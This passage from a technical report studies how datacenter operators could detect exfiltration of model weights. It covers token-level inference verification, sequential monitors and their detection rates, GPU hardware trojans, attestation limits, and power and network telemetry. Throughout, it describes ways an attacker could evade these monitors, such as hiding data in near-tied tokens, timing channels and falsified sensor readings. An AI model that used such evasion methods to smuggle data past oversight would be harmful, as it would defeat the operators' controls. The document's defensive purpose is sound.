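If the verifier accepts k different tokens at some position, an attacker can send at most log₂ k bits there without failing the check. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and a free choice from the whole vocabulary allows about 16 bits.

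Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any encoding that passes the check, so a real attacker would probably send less.

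The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the main text gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per token would cause at least one false alarm in more than 99% of 500-token answers, while the lower rate would do so in about 5%.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over many answers instead of relying on single tokens. Counting answers with a mismatch wouldn't help much, because 41% to 87% of clean answers contained one, depending on the model. But clean mismatches usually happen when two tokens are nearly tied. For each of seven thresholds, the monitor therefore records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the correct token was ahead by at least that much.

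The group used 125 clean answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate how often each kind of mismatch happens on a clean server. For each threshold, the evidence starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + stake × (event − clean rate))

The event is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets the stake based on earlier answers and raises the alarm when the average evidence across the seven thresholds reaches 200. Like the sequential tests for power, it can run indefinitely. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided later traffic resembles the clean traffic used to calibrate it.

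The group then tested the monitor on 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and attack. One attacker knew the seed and could restrict changes to near-ties, while the other didn't and so couldn't tell which token the verifier expected.

| Model | Without the seed: bits leaked per token | Median answers before alarm | With the seed: highest rate tested, bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
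|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms on clean streams. However, each model's clean streams were all drawn at random from the same 250 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate runs would be.

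The group also tried an alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rules. It missed every attack without the seed and flagged every clean stream in that comparison. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine suspicious tokens, so the result counts against this simple alarm rule but not against rerunning the model.

Results depend on the model as well as on what the attacker knows. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had clean mismatches in about 1.7% of tokens, three to four times the rate of the other two models, which gave the attacker more room to hide data. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but four models are too few to show that this design caused the higher rate.

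The small calibration set probably also made the monitor less sensitive. At the group's settings, a kind of mismatch that never appeared in 125 clean answers could still have a true rate of up to 5.6%, and the monitor has to allow for that rate. Calibrating on more clean answers would lower this limit.

At 0.030 bits per token, the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B could leak a 256-bit key in about 30 answers. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. The text-only service in Brown and colleagues' example sends 3 terabytes of answers a day, so at four bytes per token it would take about a year to send that many. Nobody has tested whether the monitor would detect a leak that lasted so long.

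### What carries over to a trojan in the chip

Both inference-verification papers assume that the attacker controls the inference server's software. A trojan in the GPU has less control, because it can't edit the gateway's logs and has to find the token scores among everything else the chip calculates. If it changes tokens, the verifier can find the mismatches just as it would if software had caused them.

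If the GPU chooses the tokens, a trojan may have access to the random numbers. An operator could move token selection to a separate machine, so that the GPU produced only the scores. This should put the trojan in a similar position to the attacker without the seed, although nobody seems to have tested it.

Calibration is a more serious problem. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor must be calibrated on answers from the same hardware it will monitor, collected when the server was known to be clean. If a trojan was already active during calibration, the monitor would treat it as normal, as would a power monitor.

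The verifier also needs different hardware, because the same trojan could change the original answer and the verifier's result in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could even run on CPUs, since it checks only a sample and doesn't need to be fast.

Different hardware rounds differently, however. *EigenAI* (2026) describes software that produced identical outputs every time on GPUs of the same generation, but never between an A100 and an H100. Karvonen and colleagues used an H200 to check Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers from both A100s and H200s. They could still detect a large change, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits. They could not detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although they could when the hardware matched. The same extra variation could help hide a trojan that made only small changes.

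*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this variation by fixing the order of the additions and using only arithmetic that a public standard defines exactly. The main matrix calculations were identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. But the method doesn't cover every part of the model, and it avoids tensor cores, the GPU's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. All three chips are also NVIDIA designs, so a trojan in a shared circuit could affect them all. Cooper and colleagues mention another system that imitates NVIDIA's arithmetic on a CPU and is about ten times slower, which may be acceptable for checking a few hundred answers.

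A cryptographic proof would let a CPU check the calculation without repeating it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a proof for Llama-2-70B that covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts. Checking the proof took 46 seconds, but the whole process took about 13.9 hours for a single request.

None of these checks would detect a message hidden in the timing of correct tokens. A trojan could slightly slow the calculation of some tokens, and the delays would reach users if the service sent each token as soon as it was ready. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such channels from their analysis but recommend sending replies at a steady pace. That would remove most of the signal, but it would delay the faster tokens.

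## Can the readings be trusted, and what would better ones cost?

Many of a datacenter's telemetry readings come from the chip under suspicion, so a trojan in that chip could corrupt them. Checking a model's answers by recomputing them on a trusted machine has a similar problem. The trusted machine needs different hardware, because otherwise the same trojan could corrupt both results.

### Who produces each reading

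Activity counters and NVLink counters are circuits on the GPU. Anyone who altered the chip during manufacture could also have altered the counters, or left the trojan's circuits unconnected to them.

The shunt resistors that measure a GPU's power sit on the board, outside the chip, but their readings probably pass through the GPU before reaching NVML. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the H100's security design from patents, driver code and experiments. It describes a small processor inside the GPU that manages the GPU's resources and communicates with the driver. The processor runs closed firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. If the power readings pass through this processor, malicious firmware could change them before the driver receives them. Someone who controlled the server's operating system could also change them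 afterwards.

The server's baseboard management controller doesn't need the driver, but it may not be an independent source. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) found that the baseboard controller and the processor's on-chip controller gave matching figures for a server's total power. Both figures could plausibly have come from the same sensors, so the match didn't show that they were accurate. Similarly, a management controller that reads power from the GPU only passes on the GPU's own figure.

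Rack power supplies, panel meters and switches take their own measurements. The table shows which readings an operator could still trust if one component were malicious but couldn't break into the others.

| Reading | Malicious GPU chip | Malicious GPU firmware | Malicious network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and link counters on the GPU | No | No | Yes |
| GPU power, through NVML or the management controller | Doubtful | No | Yes |
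| Network card's byte counters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch's byte counters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rack power supply and panel meter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate power meter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A trojan may escape detection without falsifying any readings. If it draws 1 watt and the operator's estimate of normal power is off by 10 watts, even an accurate sensor is unlikely to reveal it. False readings matter more as detectors improve.

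### What attestation proves

Attestation is a way for a device to prove which firmware and settings it is using. Gu and colleagues describe how it works on the H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key.
3. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU, follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked.
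4. The GPU signs a report with 64 records. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. If one doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

A successful check is good evidence that the GPU has a key certified by NVIDIA and is running approved firmware. This makes it much harder for an attacker to falsify power readings by installing altered firmware.

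The reference values describe known-good firmware, but no hash covers the chip's transistors. If somebody added a trojan before NVIDIA burned in the key, the chip would still receive a genuine key, load the correct firmware and pass every check. The attestation report doesn't cover the power readings either. Signing them would show that nobody had changed them after they left the GPU, but not that they were accurate.

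Organisations that promote or assess confidential computing acknowledge this limit. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) excludes attacks during chip manufacture or key injection from the threats that the technology addresses, although it includes "gross" changes such as an added debugging port. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that the technology assumes an uncompromised manufacturer and that attackers in the supply chain, including states, are out of scope.

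*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies GPUs without the manufacturer's keys, using small timing differences between individual chips as a fingerprint. This might reveal that someone had swapped a GPU, but a chip that contained a trojan from the start would have a stable fingerprint too.

### Comparing one reading with another

An operator can also check a reading against others that should agree with it. The power used by the GPUs and everything else in the rack, plus the losses in between, should equal what the rack's power supplies measure. The number of bytes a network card sends should equal the number the switch receives.

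These comparisons can expose a false reading, but not a trojan whose effects every instrument measures correctly. If a GPU's sensor includes the 5 watts a trojan draws, the rack meter does too, and the totals agree. The network card and the switch would both count a packet of stolen data. The operator still has to work out how much power or traffic the job should have needed.

The best evidence on comparing network counters comes from the long-distance networks that link datacenters. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined two weeks of counters from two large networks, in five-minute intervals. In the network it reports in detail, the counts at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% for 95% of links. The totals entering and leaving a router agreed more closely, within 0.21% for 95% of routers, because one device took all the measurements. Causes of the differences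 included clocks slightly out of step, packets still in transit and dropped packets.

A 4% difference on a full 200-gigabit connection is 8 gigabits a second, about 86 times the rate needed to send out a one-terabyte model in a day. A network card could therefore omit the whole theft from its counter and stay within that 4%. Comparing daily totals would be a much stricter test. If the two devices took their readings a second apart, the totals would differ by at most 25 gigabytes because of the delay, so the missing terabyte would be detectable unless dropped packets or other counting errors were just as large.

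When counters disagree, *CrossCheck* compares five estimates of the true traffic on a link and chooses the one with the most support. Two are the counts at each end of the link, one is the traffic that the network's planning data predicts, and two are calculated, one at each router, from the traffic on that router's other links. Krentsel and colleagues prove that this method corrects false counters on any single link, even if both ends are wrong, provided the rest of the network has only normal errors.

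The system ran on a working network for four weeks, raised no false alarms and caught the one known case of incorrect planning data. But it was designed to prevent outages, and its simulated tests covered errors of 5% or more in the planning data, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a small theft of data. The approach also works best when devices fail independently, so a datacenter that buys its GPUs, network cards and switches from one company has less protection against a compromise at that company.

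### How much a power total can miss

Power totals are harder to compare because some of the power turns into heat between the meters. Ardestani and colleagues allowed for a 4% loss in the power supplies of Meta's GB200 racks, or about 2.2 kilowatts out of 56. If the real loss were 5%, another 560 watts would be unaccounted for. Spread over 36 GPUs, that is more than 15 watts each, or over three times the power of the 5-watt trojan in the earlier examples.

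The losses also differ between machines. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compared server readings on the Sierra supercomputer with readings from wall meters that each covered 360 servers. Power supplies and other losses accounted for a gap of about 15%, and network switches added 15 watts per server. The researchers had to install another meter to find the switches' share.

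The rack reading adds its own error. Meta found that its power supplies consistently overreported power, so the sum of the component readings should fall short of the rack reading even when every GPU sensor is accurate. A 1% bias would be 492 watts on a 49.2-kilowatt rack. If all 36 GPUs each drew 5 extra watts that their sensors missed, the shortfall would grow by 180 watts, well below the 492 watts from that bias.

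An operator could measure the usual shortfall and look for changes, but would miss a trojan that had been active from the beginning. Meta's more accurate instruments don't solve this problem across the fleet, because an oscilloscope is too intrusive to attach to every rack and a panel meter can't measure each rack separately.

Even laboratory meters have some error. The one Kocher and colleagues used was accurate to within 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. At their settings, the error could be up to about 8.5 watts on a server drawing 3,000 watts through four power supplies. Comparing totals is therefore a reasonable way to catch a sensor that underreports power by 100 watts, but it works poorly when the gap is only 5 watts.

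### Separate meters, probes and taps

A meter on the GPU's own supply cables avoids most of these problems. PowerSensor3, the open-source meter mentioned earlier, takes 20,000 readings a second, with a worst-case error of 4.2 or 5 watts on each 12-volt line. Most of that error is random noise from the current sensor, so averaging reduces it. On one 12-volt module, van der Vlugt and colleagues measured noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 watts at 20,000 readings a second, and 0.16 watts when the readings were averaged down to 1,000 a second. In a 50-hour test under a steady load, the average reading moved by 0.09 watts either way.

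The attack described earlier made an A100's power swing by 135 watts at 5,000 hertz. The GPU's own power reading is averaged over 25 milliseconds, so the swing would add at most 0.3 watts to it. PowerSensor3 averages over 50 microseconds, so by the same calculation it would show about 90% of the swing, or 122 watts. The real figure could be lower because the meter sits upstream of the card's capacitors, which smooth fast changes.

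PowerSensor3 is hard to use in the largest clusters. It fits plug-in cards and needs a modified connector to measure the power they draw through the slot. A GB200, however, is part of a larger board and can draw 1,200 watts. PowerSensor3 also sends its data over USB. If it is connected to the suspect server, malicious software there could alter the data, so a separate computer should collect it.

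*DiG* (Libri, Bartolini and Benini, 2018) describes a working 45-server cluster in which each server had a small monitoring computer that received 50,000 power readings a second, with an uncertainty below 1%. The power sensor shared a current-measuring circuit with the server's management controller, which saved money but meant that a fault in that circuit would affect both. The sensor measured the whole server's power, so on an 8-kilowatt GPU server a 1% error would be 80 watts. Averaging would reduce the random part of that error, but the readings still wouldn't show which GPU had caused a change in power.

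Electromagnetic probes need no connection to the supply cables, and they were much more useful than routine telemetry in the earlier experiment with rapid power swings. But they may also pick up signals from neighbouring equipment, and they don't measure watts directly. The sensor that Arefin and Serwadda plugged into a USB or HDMI port could also help a defender, because it would be harder for malware on the computer to disable than monitoring software would be.

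A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a separate recorder. On an optical cable, a tap can be a simple splitter with no chip to compromise. Taps are most practical on the few connections that lead out of the datacenter. Inside a server, a tap could count the bytes in encrypted traffic but not check what they contained. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a security mode that encrypts traffic on both PCIe and NVLink.

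### Every GPU or a sample

The parts for a PowerSensor3 cost up to €100. At that price, comparable meters would cost up to €8.3 million for all 83,000 of Meta's GPUs, or up to €30,000 for 300 of them, excluding design and installation.

If a share f of the GPUs carry a trojan and the operator picks n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one infected GPU is about

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

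A sample of 300 GPUs has a 95% chance of including an infected one if 1% of the GPUs are infected, but less than a 4% chance if only ten in the cluster are. Even if the sample includes an infected GPU, the meter still has to detect it.

Metering a sample of GPUs is therefore suited to detecting a trojan that affects a whole batch, or firmware that falsifies readings across the fleet, but full coverage is better for detecting trojans in a few targeted chips. Rotating 300 meters to new GPUs every day would cover the cluster in about nine months, but could miss a trojan that was inactive on the day its GPU was metered.

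### The cost of the data

At 1,000 four-byte readings a second, the data from all 83,000 GPUs would be

83,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 29 TB per day

A year's readings would take up about 10.5 petabytes, not counting timestamps, backups or analysis. At PowerSensor3's full rate, the same cluster would produce about 570 terabytes a day.

Sending the data is fairly easy, since 29 terabytes a day is about 2.7 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of the cluster's network capacity. Searching it for many possible signals and investigating the results is harder.

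Monitoring computers beside the servers could do much of the search. Those that Libri and colleagues used could calculate which frequencies were present in each 40-millisecond stretch of power readings, using about 7% of their processor time. If each GPU's monitor sent only the strength of 50 frequency bands once a second, at four bytes per band, the cluster would produce 1.4 terabytes of data a day instead of 29.

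Summaries can omit the pattern an investigator later looks for, so a local buffer of raw readings would help. At 1,000 readings a second, one gigabyte of memory holds 69 hours of data from one GPU, so after an alarm the monitor could save the readings from nearly three days before it.

Building better monitoring into the GPU would avoid the extra boxes, but it would slow the GPU down and leave the manufacturer in charge of the readings. Almusaddar and colleagues propose on-chip checks that lengthen running time by 4.6% on average. Across 83,000 GPUs, the lost work would equal the output of about 3,650 GPUs.

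### When telemetry leaks the secret

Detailed power readings can reveal what a chip is calculating. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from encryption, in which a program reads a secret key one bit at a time. The program doubles a value for every bit, then also performs an addition if the bit is 1. If addition draws a different amount of power than doubling, anyone with a fast enough power trace can read the key from it. The programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy addition for every 0, but only if they know about the problem.

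Such attacks don't always need a physical meter. Arefin and Serwadda review studies in which researchers extracted encryption keys through Intel's power-reporting software or inferred the design of neural networks from nvidia-smi readings.

NVIDIA's activity counters carry a similar risk. NVIDIA's drivers closed them to ordinary users after researchers published a side-channel attack in 2018, according to the company's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. Starting with driver version R610, an administrator can give a user access to counters for the user's own programs without opening the counters for the whole GPU. The permission applies to every GPU the user can already reach and can't be limited to one.

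Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server, also leaves an honest operator with less to monitor. Gu and colleagues tried to read every location in a 16-megabyte block of the H100's control registers from the server. About 8% returned a value other than zero or an error in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

A trojan could also leak data through the telemetry itself. Suppose it could hide one bit in each power reading, and an outsider could read the log. At ten readings a second, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 seconds. At 1,000 readings a second, the key would leak in a quarter of a second, although a one-terabyte model would still take about 250 years. An operator who collects finer data should therefore restrict who can read it, and give most engineers averages over longer intervals, which are good enough for maintenance.

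### Is finer monitoring worth it?

The case for a separate power meter is strongest for fast signals, because storing more readings from the GPU's own sensor can't recover a 5,000-hertz swing that the sensor has averaged away. A separate meter would also show whether that sensor was accurate. Engineers could use the same data to find failing hardware and manage power swings, so the security budget need not cover the whole cost.

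Additional meters would help much less with slow signals, because errors in estimating normal power would probably still exceed the sensor noise. Better job logs would help more. Thousands of additional meters would also need maintenance and security updates, and the operator would have to trust their makers as part of its supply chain.

A sensible compromise would be to keep slow records for every GPU, put fast independent meters on a changing random sample, and monitor every outside connection with equipment from a different manufacturer. This could still miss a trojan that acts rarely, briefly or quietly. Putting a fast meter on every GPU to catch such a trojan would be hard to justify until a blind test with small added loads shows that these meters can detect a few extra watts on a busy GPU without constant false alarms.
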